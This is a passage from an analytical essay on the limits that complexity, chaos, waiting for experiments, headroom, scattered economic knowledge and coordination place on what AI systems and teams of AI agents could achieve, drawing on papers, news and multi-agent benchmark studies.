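The assumption concerned 3-SAT, the puzzle of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no answers satisfies every condition in a list. A condition might be "Anna works on Monday, or Ben works on Tuesday, or the shop stays shut". In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that a puzzle with *n* unknowns takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. If a method achieved that rate, a million times as much computing would let it handle about 20/*c*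 more unknowns, however large the puzzle already was.

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved this hypothesis. The exponent in the models' algorithms grows as *n* log log *n*/√log *n*, which eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an interview with leading researchers, reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi were helping to organise an independent review, working with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Brunner and colleagues also treat it as false.

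Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm does not help anyone solve a real puzzle faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, calculates how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm beats the best older ones. Even with the paper's improvements, and for puzzles with only as many conditions as unknowns, the threshold is about 2^420 conditions, or about 10^126. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The threshold for puzzles in general is far higher. Fortnow adds that the discovery offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for finding which bills add up to a given total.

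Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older, weaker assumption, which Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. Under this assumption, no method can solve puzzles of this kind, of length *L*, in about 2^(*L*^(1 − *ε*)) steps, for any fixed *ε* above zero. They show that many known hardness results still hold under it, with only slightly smaller exponents. An algorithm that violated the older assumption might still not be much use. If its exponent were *L*^0.99, it would take about 2^933 steps to solve a puzzle of length 1,000, instead of 2^1,000.

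The episode weakens the reply that computational limits constrain every system, because some of those limits are conjectures and AI systems may already have overturned one. So far, though, the change is only theoretical, and a million extra computers would add the same number of choices to a real plan as before.

### Chaos and the length of forecasts

Laplace imagined in 1814 that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the whole future from the present positions of things and the forces acting on them. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson reply that such an intelligence would need perfect measurements. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast made from nearly correct measurements is reliable only for a while.

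The length of a useful forecast follows from the rate of growth. Call the time in which an error grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, the error-growth time *τ*. If the first measurement is off by *d* and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *D*, it lasts for a time *T*, where

*D* = *d* × *e*^(*T*/*τ*), so *T* = *τ* × ln(*D*/*d*).

Measuring a thousand times more precisely replaces *d* with *d*/1,000. The new forecast lasts for

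*τ* × ln(1,000 × *D*/*d*) = *T* + *τ* × ln 1,000,

and ln 1,000 is about 6.9. The improvement therefore adds about seven error-growth times, whatever the precision was before.

Suppose the error in a storm's predicted position grows by a factor of about 2.7 each day, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 1,000 km. Knowing the storm's current position to within a kilometre would give about seven days of warning, to within a metre about fourteen, and to within a millimetre about twenty-one. In the real atmosphere, very small errors can grow faster than large ones, so extra precision may add even less warning time.

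Heninger and Johnson say weather simulations can currently forecast about ten days ahead, beyond which a place's historical averages are more accurate. Better measurements could extend that range, but uncertainty at the scale of atoms would eventually prevent further gains, however well the work was organised. A million copies of an AI system could run a million simulations of a storm, but all would start from the same imperfect measurements.

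A forecaster may still be able to predict averages. We can't say whether it will rain in a given town on a given day next year, but we know roughly how much rain the town gets in a typical spring. Heninger and Johnson note that for some systems even the averages may be unknowable, because the system's typical behaviour changes unpredictably over time or depends on how it started.

Readers objected that intelligence involves more than prediction. People cope with bad weather by building roofs, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. One reader argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, since a tiny push grows as fast as a tiny error. Another answered that the controller has to keep steering, because the system soon departs from the plan if the controller loses contact with it.

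Steering a system considerably relaxes the limit on predicting it. With an error-growth time of one day, a controller who can measure and correct the system twice a day needs to forecast only half a day ahead, and errors grow by about 65% in that time. This works for a machine in a laboratory but is much harder for a storm, which nobody can measure everywhere or push hard enough, or for a society, whose members make their own plans.

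### Processes that run at their own pace

Experiments take time too. Suppose one of 1,024 batches of a chemical spoils a reaction, and a test takes a month. Testing the batches one at a time could take 85 years. A better researcher would test a mixture of samples from half the batches, then keep halving the group that contains the bad one, which takes ten months. An even better one would number the batches in binary and test ten mixtures at once, each containing samples from every batch with a 1 in a particular position. After one month, the mixtures that spoiled the reaction would show which digits of the bad batch's number are 1s, and so identify it.

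Good organisation has cut 85 years to a month in this case, but no researcher who depends on that test could finish in less than a month. According to Genewein and colleagues, the weather, living organisms, economies and societies may be impossible to simulate precisely enough to avoid real experiments.

How close this limit is to human scale depends on how much of a project's time is spent waiting. Waiting caps the speed-up just as serial steps do in Amdahl's law. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, infinitely fast reasoning would make the project ten times faster, but if it takes up nine-tenths, the project would be only about 11% faster. Mathematics involves almost no waiting, while a direct test of a treatment meant to add ten years to people's lives would take decades. A blood test that predicted lifespan could shorten later trials, but researchers would first need enough data on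 how long people with different results had lived.

These calculations hold the number and length of experiments fixed. A more capable researcher might need three rounds of trials where people would need ten, and a large advantage is more likely to come from needing fewer rounds.

### How much room lies above people

All these limits rule out escape in the strong sense, but they do not show how far an AI system could surpass people. That depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Heninger and Johnson write that headroom can be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

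Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2016 that intelligence has a limit because, beyond some horizon, uncertainty dominates and more computing no longer improves decisions. Kaj Sotala accepts in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) that prediction has limits, but denies that people are anywhere near them. For example, if the best possible forecast reached twenty days ahead and people could manage only ten, Lawrence's horizon would exist, but an AI system could still forecast twice as far ahead as people do.

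Sotala's review of human expertise adds a reason to expect room for improvement on human experts in some fields. People develop real skill when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Intelligence analysts face varied cases and often never learn the outcome. When experts in a field do no better than novices, its events may be unpredictable, or they may follow patterns that no expert has seen enough cases to learn. Pooling cases across copies of an AI system could help only if such patterns exist and the copies find out how the cases ended.

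Mathematicians can sometimes prove what the best possible method would achieve, which lets them measure how far existing methods fall short of it. An important example is multiplying two square grids of numbers with *n* rows each, an operation AI models perform constantly. The ordinary method takes about *n*^3 steps, and by 2024 people had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed a method with an exponent of 2.25, and in November it claimed a proof that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2.

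If OpenAI is right, people had come fairly close to the limit. For grids with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, they had reduced the number of steps about 6,000-fold and could have reduced it only another fivefold. But Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, which would have left a further reduction of about 170-fold. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) states that the computer check of OpenAI's proof covered only a narrower version of the claim, that nobody had announced an independent review, and that the proof will not make any real computer faster.

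For most tasks nobody can calculate the ceiling, so the only way to show that people are below it is to beat the best human performance. This has happened in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations devoted to computer-checked mathematics certified the proof, which is 17 million lines of code, within about a day. Alpöge said he had found it with Claude, which had "far outpaced" him near the end. A person working with an AI system had therefore done what unaided mathematicians had not managed in more than 160 years, though unaided mathematicians might have found a proof eventually.

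### Persuasion and forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in forecasting and persuasion, two fields that matter for power over people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

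Early evidence suggests that people are not near the limit of persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint that Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If the result holds up, experienced professionals were well below the limit for raising donations. It doesn't show where that limit is, since a better system might raise still more.

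It also does not refute all of their prediction. A donation costs the donor money, but people often give to causes they already approve of, and few would say that a charity had talked them into harming themselves. Persuading someone to give up their savings or betray an employer could be much harder, since they might consult a friend or wait a day before deciding.

Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this affects the whole brain. If chaos makes some behaviour unpredictable, even a superintelligence would struggle to control one particular person precisely for a long time. But a fundraiser or political campaign only needs its messages to move enough people on average, so an AI system could be a powerful campaigner even if it couldn't predict what any one voter would do.

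Forecasting is harder to judge, because a forecaster's score does not show how much of the error was avoidable. Sotala describes a tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, in which the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. The tournament used the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.5. Superforecasters scored 0.25 after the first year, against 0.37 for other participants, and 0.07 by the end of the second.

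The best possible score might be above a perfect 0, so the superforecasters' 0.07 doesn't show how much better a forecaster could have done. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, the best forecast is 90%, which scores an average of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. If every event in the second year's questions had a true chance of roughly 96%, no forecaster could have expected to beat 0.07. But if someone with better information could have known every outcome in advance, the best possible score would have been 0.

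The analysts had not reached the limit of what could be predicted, because other people forecast more accurately without the analysts' secret information. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead, so events were predictable further ahead than most participants' results suggested. To show that even better forecasts were possible, an AI system would have to beat the superforecasters on a shared set of questions large enough to rule out luck. Failing to beat them would not prove that they had reached the limit, since the AI system might be a worse forecaster.

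Organising more forecasters could improve predictions, but probably less if they are copies of one AI model than if they are people. Tetlock's best method for combining the volunteers' predictions gave the right outcome a probability above 50% in 86% of daily forecasts. Copies of one model would probably make much the same mistakes, so pooling their forecasts would add little unless each had learned something the others had not.

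## Scattered knowledge and central direction

In an economy, millions of people know useful things about their own work that nobody else knows. The socialist calculation debate is about whether one authority could direct it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace the debate back to 1920, when Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership, factories and machines would have no real market prices. A planner therefore could not tell where they were worth most. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that no board could ever have that information.

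### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek began by conceding that if one mind knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources, finding the best use of those resources would be a problem of pure logic. But this knowledge exists only in scattered pieces, some of which contradict each other. He accepted that a body of experts might collect most scientific knowledge, but he was more concerned with facts about particular places and moments. One person knows that a machine is idle, another knows that a warehouse has surplus stock, and a shipper earns a living from knowing which steamers will sail half-empty.

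Much of this knowledge soon goes out of date. In Hayek's view, economic problems arise only because things change, and a steady supply of goods depends on constant small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. Statistics cannot convey such details to a planner, because statisticians must combine things that differ in place and quality. A national total for spare timber would not show which planks were long enough for a particular roof. Some local knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words.

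Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must make the decisions. They also need to know how their choices affect the rest of the economy, and they learn this from prices. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Users of tin then economise, and demand for substitutes grows, although hardly any of these people know why the price rose.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell object in *Information and Economics* (1997) that a price leaves out too much. They point out that a manufacturer should respond differently if tin is expensive because of a miners' strike than if the world's reserves are running out. They are right that people often need to know why a price has changed, but this doesn't help a planner find the idle machine.

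### The size of the sums

Hayek's 1945 argument about scattered knowledge would hold even if the planner had an infinitely fast computer. A separate objection to planning is that the calculations are too long. Cockshott and Cottrell note that Hayek used this objection elsewhere. An AI system might overcome either obstacle without overcoming the other.

In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long it would take to calculate the best plan. He assumed that planners would use linear programming, which chooses how much of each good to make so as to maximise a weighted total, within limits on labour, materials and machines. For *n* quantities, *m* limits and a tolerated error of *ε*, the best guarantee he gives is a number of steps proportional to

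(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*^2 × log(1/*ε*).

If the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of quantities, *n*, the computing time grows as *n*^3.5, so a plan a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long to compute.

By one estimate, the Soviet Union had 12 million products in 1983, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. Shalizi generously allowed one second to compute a plan of that size. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. A thousand locations would raise the number of goods to 12 billion and the computing time to about a thousand years.

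A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about seven times as many quantities in the same time. Approximation works well for delivery routes but saves little time here. Accepting an error of 1% instead of 0.1% would cut the time by only a third. Calculating the best prices and letting firms trade at them would not help either. Shalizi reports that the known methods for finding those prices take as long as finding the plan.

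Still, the thousand-year calculation would take about three seconds if computers became ten billion times faster, which is how much effective compute would grow in ten years at Genewein and colleagues' rate. Applying that rate here is optimistic, because part of it comes from better AI algorithms, which might not speed up this kind of calculation. The plan could also grow, because goods that spoil, or that people need on a certain date, have to be planned by time as well as place. Treating each day of the year separately would turn the three seconds into about 90 years.

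Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs about the same whether it is full or nearly empty, and a plan can't include a third of a flight. When a plan contains many such all-or-nothing choices, no known method is fast in every case. But the formula is only an upper limit, and Shalizi acknowledges that real economies might have some structure that makes planning easier.

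Shalizi also considers splitting the plan among many computers that ignore most of one another's work. This would be much faster, but each computer would then be like a firm, and the mismatches between their plans would resemble the disorder of a market. Letting the computers trade would reduce the mismatches. He cites a result by Rob Axtell that trade between pairs can approach balanced prices in a time that grows only as *n*^2, although the outcome depends partly on the order of the trades. If a million copies of an AI system divided up an economy this way, they would recreate something like a market.

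### A balanced plan and the best plan

Cockshott and Cottrell think computers can already handle the calculations for economic planning. Flores (2023), in *How (Not) to Economically Plan in the Age of Climate Crisis*, credits their book *Towards a New Socialism* with reviving the debate in the 1990s by offering algorithms that people could try on their own computers. Planners in their scheme start with a list of the final goods society wants, based on votes about public services and on what consumers buy. They also need a table of the inputs that go into each product.

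The computer then works backwards. For example, society might want 100 tonnes of steel. Making each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and producing each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. The 100 tonnes of steel require 50 tonnes of coal. That coal requires 5 more tonnes of steel, which require 2.5 more tonnes of coal, and so on. The additions soon become tiny, and the totals settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 tonnes of coal.

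Most products have few direct inputs, so the work in each round grows roughly in proportion to the number of products. Cockshott and Cottrell found that about a dozen rounds gave an acceptable approximation, and estimated that a 1990s supercomputer could finish a plan for a whole economy in under an hour.

This solves an easier problem than Shalizi's, so it does not refute him. The result is a balanced plan, in which every producer gets the inputs it needs, but not necessarily the best plan. The table must already specify whether a bridge uses steel or concrete and which mill supplies it. Planners who want to compare the alternatives still face Shalizi's problem. A balanced plan may be good enough, however, and markets don't find the best plan either. Shalizi points out that fixed costs also undermine the theorems on market efficiency.

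Some critics have argued that economic planning is impossible in principle. In *Is Economic Planning Hypercomputational?*, Cottrell, Cockshott and Michaelson reject one such argument, which Murphy based on the mathematician Georg Cantor's work on infinity. A real planner deals with a finite number of goods and can round every price to the nearest cent, so infinity does not make planning impossible.

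Cockshott and Cottrell also tried to answer Hayek by counting messages. In their model of a market, a firm and its supplier exchange four messages in each round: a request for a price, a quotation, an order and a delivery note. Planners who already have the table of inputs need only the orders and delivery notes, plus a short report of each firm's stocks. If 50,000 firms have 100 suppliers each, the market needs 20 million messages per round and the plan about 10 million. But the saving depends on technology staying the same after the first round, and Hayek's argument is about constant change.

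### Choosing what to maximise

Planners who could calculate perfectly would still need a goal. Shalizi's planners have to decide how many towels are worth one nappy, and make similar choices for every other good. A company can compare towels and nappies by their profit, but a whole economy can't. Profit is a claim on goods that other people produce, and it makes no sense for an economy to maximise its claims on itself.

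Voters could choose between summaries of rival plans, but officials would still have to fill in millions of details, and those choices also favour some people over others. A dictator would not solve the problem, because nobody has real preferences about 12 million products. An AI planner could consult every citizen at length and show them what they would have to give up under each option. If half wanted shorter working hours and half wanted more goods, it would still have to favour one side or find a compromise, and no amount of computing would determine which compromise is right.

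### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote their chapter in September 2025 for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, by which they mean AI that can do all human cognitive work. They argue that such AI would weaken Hayek's case by making more local knowledge transferable. It can digitise and search written records, and learn unwritten skills from recordings of experts at work, such as transcripts and eye-movement data. It can also find patterns that nobody on the spot has noticed, for example in fraud. They suggest that Walmart's head office can now learn more from detailed sales data about a customer's taste for peppermint ice cream than a local shopkeeper knows.

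AI also lets a head office process more of the information it receives, since models can read longer documents and look up relevant facts in very large collections. The chapter uses a model of who should own a firm's assets to set out the conditions for central control. In a chain of *N* cafés, managers can put effort into learning local tastes. If only the managers can hold that knowledge, the chain does better when they own the cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to make the effort.

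If the knowledge can move to head office, central ownership is better whenever

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *K* is the number of cafés that head office can process, *λ* is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of extra effort, and *α* is the share of a manager's contribution that she could achieve without head office. With 100 cafés and *α* = 0.2, joint direction has to multiply the value of extra effort by about 1.2 if head office can process every café, and by about 12 if it can process only ten. These figures are not exact thresholds, because central ownership can be better even when the condition fails.

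The model shows why processing power matters, but it assumes that knowledge can move to head office and that all the cafés are alike. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that knowledge can move from head office to the cafés. If every café had a copy of head office's AI, each would have head office's knowledge and could also see this morning's queue. Head office would then be most useful for decisions that affect several cafés.

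Past trends partly support their prediction. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. These companies also buy and sell at market prices, so their success shows that firms can plan on a larger scale, but not that anyone could plan without a market. Even Patel's fully automated firm relied on profits and losses as an outside test.

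### Trials, false reports and AI agents

Some facts do not exist until someone acts. Nobody knows whether a street can support a second bakery until one opens, and a survey is a weak substitute because people can say yes without buying anything. People also may not know what they want. Cockshott and Cottrell observe that many Christmas shoppers decide only when they see the goods and their prices, so the planners in their proposal would watch what sells. Shalizi adds that people may dislike the results of a plan they voted for, so planners need continual feedback. An AI planner could open trial bakeries without private owners, but it would still have to wait to see whether enough customers came.

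Planners also depend on people who may have reasons to mislead them. A factory manager who can make 100 coats from a batch of cloth may report that he can make only 80, so that his target is easy to meet. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical way to deal with such lies. Targets can also distort the work. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) discusses *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's book about Soviet planning. It notes that a factory judged by quantity would rather make ten million defective products than slightly fewer excellent ones. The review adds that the main trouble in the book was allocation, meaning that factories could not get what they needed.

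Meters and cameras could expose many false reports about coats. If copies of an AI system ran the factories and shared its goal, they would have no reason to make false reports. But people would still have private information about their own needs. If treatment depended on how much pain patients reported, some would exaggerate, and the planner would have no direct way to check.

An economy in which everyone uses AI may also be harder to plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe a "red queen" problem, in which some machines create new situations as fast as others learn to deal with the old ones. If firms revised their plans every hour instead of every month, a planner would have about 720 times as many revisions to follow. Some firms would also try to predict the planner's next move. Better AI would not help the planner keep up if it helped the firms just as much. A single AI system that ran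 every firm would avoid this contest, but its copies would have to keep one another informed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list further reasons to leave decisions with people on the spot. AI systems may lack data on rare cases, people may be better at reading a face or a voice, and the law may require a human decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to overcome more of the technical obstacles with time, so they predict much more central control, though not of every decision.

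### Which parts depend on human limits

Hayek's point about statistics depends mostly on human limits. Planners used totals because no office could read every record, but an AI system might. Cockshott and Cottrell give a modern counterpart to his example of half-empty steamers. Since the 1970s, airlines have used central booking systems that show which flights have free seats. The tacit skills of people on the spot may also become easier to share, to the extent that AI can learn them from recordings.

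His point about change depends only partly on human limits. A planner that receives reports every minute rather than every month can direct work that changes daily, but it still has to wait for events to happen and for trials to finish. Faster reporting and processing therefore offer an escape in the weak sense, and Shalizi accepts that planning will work over a wider area as computing power grows. Conflicting aims and the lies they encourage are a different kind of obstacle, and would remain as long as the planner served people who wanted different things.

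Prices are useful even to a mind without human limits. Hayek held that a single mind that knew everything about a small economy would still give each scarce resource a number showing its worth relative to the others. Otherwise it would have to rework the whole plan after every small change. An AI system directing an entire economy would probably need such numbers too, even if nobody paid them as prices.

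## What teams of AI agents have shown so far

Copies of an AI system running a factory or an economy would have to work together well for months. So far, researchers have mostly tested small teams on tasks that last minutes or hours. Some of these teams do much better than a single agent and others do much worse, even when the tasks look similar.

### Better at finance, worse at Minecraft

In one of the broadest comparisons, Kim, Gu and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the strongest. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so its members had to share it.

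Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. Members of an independent team never communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work, checks the results and combines them. Members of a decentralised team debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between members.

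The table gives average success rates.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | About 55% | 63.1% |
| Office work | 62.9% | About 56% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | About 21% | 31.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

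Averaged over all the teams and tasks, working in a team made almost no difference compared with using a single agent, but the effect varied by task. Centralised teams succeeded 81% more often than a single agent at financial research. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent at office work and web research. In the video game Minecraft, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

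Judging by the logs, the results seem to depend on whether a task contains enough separate work for several agents. To build a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. In financial research, by contrast, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third studied the effects on operations.

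Kim and colleagues gave the two sets of tasks almost the same complexity score, so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. Amdahl's law would predict that a team gains little speed on work that must be done step by step. These teams also solved fewer tasks, because messages between agents used up a budget that a single agent could devote to the problem.

### What the overhead figures mean

Kim and colleagues measure overhead by counting turns, the rounds in which an agent reasons and responds. A single agent needed 7.2 turns per task on average. Independent teams needed 58% more, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more.

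The average budget was only 4,800 tokens, or a few thousand words. Divided evenly among turns, that would give a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team about 110, enough for a few sentences.

However, the budgets may not have matched as closely as the study states. Centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies they used about three times as many tokens. If so, their losses look worse and their gains took more tokens than the comparison suggests.

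Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to find out which features of a team predict its success. Neither overhead nor their measure of how errors spread has a direct effect distinguishable from zero, though the error measure does matter in combination with how well a single agent performs. An earlier version of the study covered only four of the six task sets. On those four, overhead seems to do more harm when a task involves many tools, but across all six that effect is not distinguishable from zero.

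Overhead may still be harmful. The statistical model assigns the same overhead to every team with the same structure, whatever its task. With only five values to compare, it can't easily separate the effect of overhead from the effects of other differences between the structures. The coordination measures also add little to its predictions. The AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents alone predict 36.0% of the variation in success, and adding all the other measures raises that to 37.3%.

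The earlier version also reported that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many more answers a team gets wrong. Independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks overall, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. These failure rates also seem to date from the earlier version, since they match the averages for the four original task sets.

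Kim and colleagues are most confident that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. On the two newer task sets, this rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set they checked. This is plausible, since a team can add little to an agent that already solves 90% of its tasks. But their strictest statistical test supports a weaker claim, that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. One exception to the rule is the office tasks, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time and decentralised teams 66.4%.

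### How agents fail together

Cemri and colleagues (2025) list 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, in a classification that Kim and colleagues build on. The failures fall into three groups: poor specification of the work, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of results. Only the second group is specific to teams, since a single agent can also receive unclear instructions or fail to notice a mistake.

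Kim and colleagues found that coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were rare in simple teams, at 1.8% in centralised teams and 3.2% in decentralised ones. The rate reached 12.4% in hybrid teams, where agents had to follow both an orchestrator and each other. Centralised teams also left out relevant earlier information less often than single agents did (8.3% of the time, compared with 15.8% to 25.2%). An orchestrator that collects every agent's findings can therefore prevent some errors, at least while the team is small enough for it to keep up.

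### A longer run or a second agent

Even a good team may be a poor use of computing power if one agent could do as well by thinking longer. Liu and colleagues, whose model of garbled votes appeared earlier, derive a condition under which a team is the better choice.

Call an agent's edge the difference between its chance of being right and its chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question. While the edge is small, suppose that it grows in proportion to *x*^*β*, where *x* is the computing power the agent uses. Suppose also that combining the votes of *N* agents multiplies their edge by *N*^*s*. If a budget *B* is split equally, each agent has *B*/*N*, and the team's edge divided by that of a single agent with the whole budget is

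*N*^*s* × (*B*/*N*)^*β* / *B*^*β* = *N*^(*s* − *β*).

The team wins if *s* is larger than *β* and loses if it is smaller.

For example, nine agents could vote in groups of three, and the three groups could then vote on the final answer. If the agents' errors are independent and no message is garbled, each vote multiplies a small edge by about 1.5, so two rounds multiply it by about 2.25. With *β* = 0.5, a single agent with nine times the computing power would triple its edge and outperform the team. With *β* = 0.25, its edge would grow only about 1.7 times, and the team would perform better.

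Shared errors, a particular risk with copies of one model, can reverse that result. If the correlation between voters' errors is 0.5, each vote multiplies the edge by only 1.25, and two rounds by about 1.6. The single agent then wins even with *β* = 0.25.

Real agents can gain very little from a longer run. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents classify the points of a network, a machine-learning task scored from 0 to 100. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a model far smaller than the leading ones. A single agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared notes for six hours, also twelve agent-hours in total, raised the average by 5.4 points. This was only one task, but it shows how an agent can get stuck in a way that more time does not fix.

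### Ten teams of ten

Wang and colleagues then compared different ways to organise 100 agents, each working for twelve hours. They used twelve tasks, including making code for graphics chips run faster, writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. A program could score each attempt at every task, so the researchers only had to keep the best one.

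The agents could all work separately, as one large team or in smaller teams. Teams had no manager or assigned roles, but members could post notes on a shared forum at any time. The best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks, and scored 27% higher on average. On the proof-writing task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

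The expected result depends on the average score and on how much luck varies it. If scores follow a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* attempts has an expected score of

*μ* + *σa*(*N*),

where *a*(*N*) is 0 for one attempt, about 1.5 for ten and about 2.5 for a hundred. On the network task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. A hundred agents have more chances to be lucky, but on this task the teams' higher average is worth more. A single team of 100 has only one chance, so its expected score is just its average.

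Wang and colleagues also tested whether communication helped a single small team. On the network task, a team of ten agents averaged 79.0, while the best of ten agents working separately averaged 69.1. The team and the separate agents ran for the same time, and the team was ahead on eight of the twelve tasks. This is good evidence that copies of today's models can gain from sharing their work, without extra computing.

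Teams did not keep improving as they grew. Wang and colleagues tried teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and scores fell on all four when the team grew from 64 to 100. Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Copying on the forum may be part of the reason. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This spreads a good idea quickly, but a large team may all end up exploring the same one.

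The evidence against large teams is limited, though. Wang and colleagues ran each large size only one to five times, and in teams of 64 and 100 the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts. A better forum might have helped those teams. On the network task, the best arrangement was two teams of 50, and both reached the maximum score.

These results also cannot show whether AI coordination has reached the threshold in Imas and colleagues' model at which each new member raises output per member. A solution that scores 79 is better than one that scores 52, but nobody can say how many workers' output the higher score represents.

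Teams of agents running a cheap model may compete with a much stronger model. For the price of five runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, teams of Qwen agents beat its best score on four of eight tasks. However, Wang and colleagues priced the Qwen agents by the cost of running the chips and GPT-5.6-sol by what OpenAI charges, which may include a profit.

### Recognising the right answer

Many tasks have no automatic scorer, so a group of agents can produce the right answer but fail to pick it out from the others. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* by running the same agent eight times on each question.

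On a set of hard web-search questions, the model GLM-4.7-Flash answered 27% correctly in a single run. When it ran eight times, at least one run was right on 59% of the questions. A majority vote among the runs was right on only 33%, because a correct answer that appears once is outvoted by a wrong answer that appears twice.

Lee and colleagues instead had one more agent inspect the eight logs. It could search them for keywords and read any passage in full, so it did not need to fit them all into its context window. It got 56% right, close to what a perfect judge would have scored by choosing among the eight answers.

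Across six sets of tasks and three models, this method raised the average score by 13 to 18 points over a single run. Reading the logs added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs. Having agents summarise every log before combining them added 41% and did worse, especially on long reports, where the summaries lost details. Copies of an AI can therefore lose less information in a handover by keeping the full record and letting another copy look up what matters.

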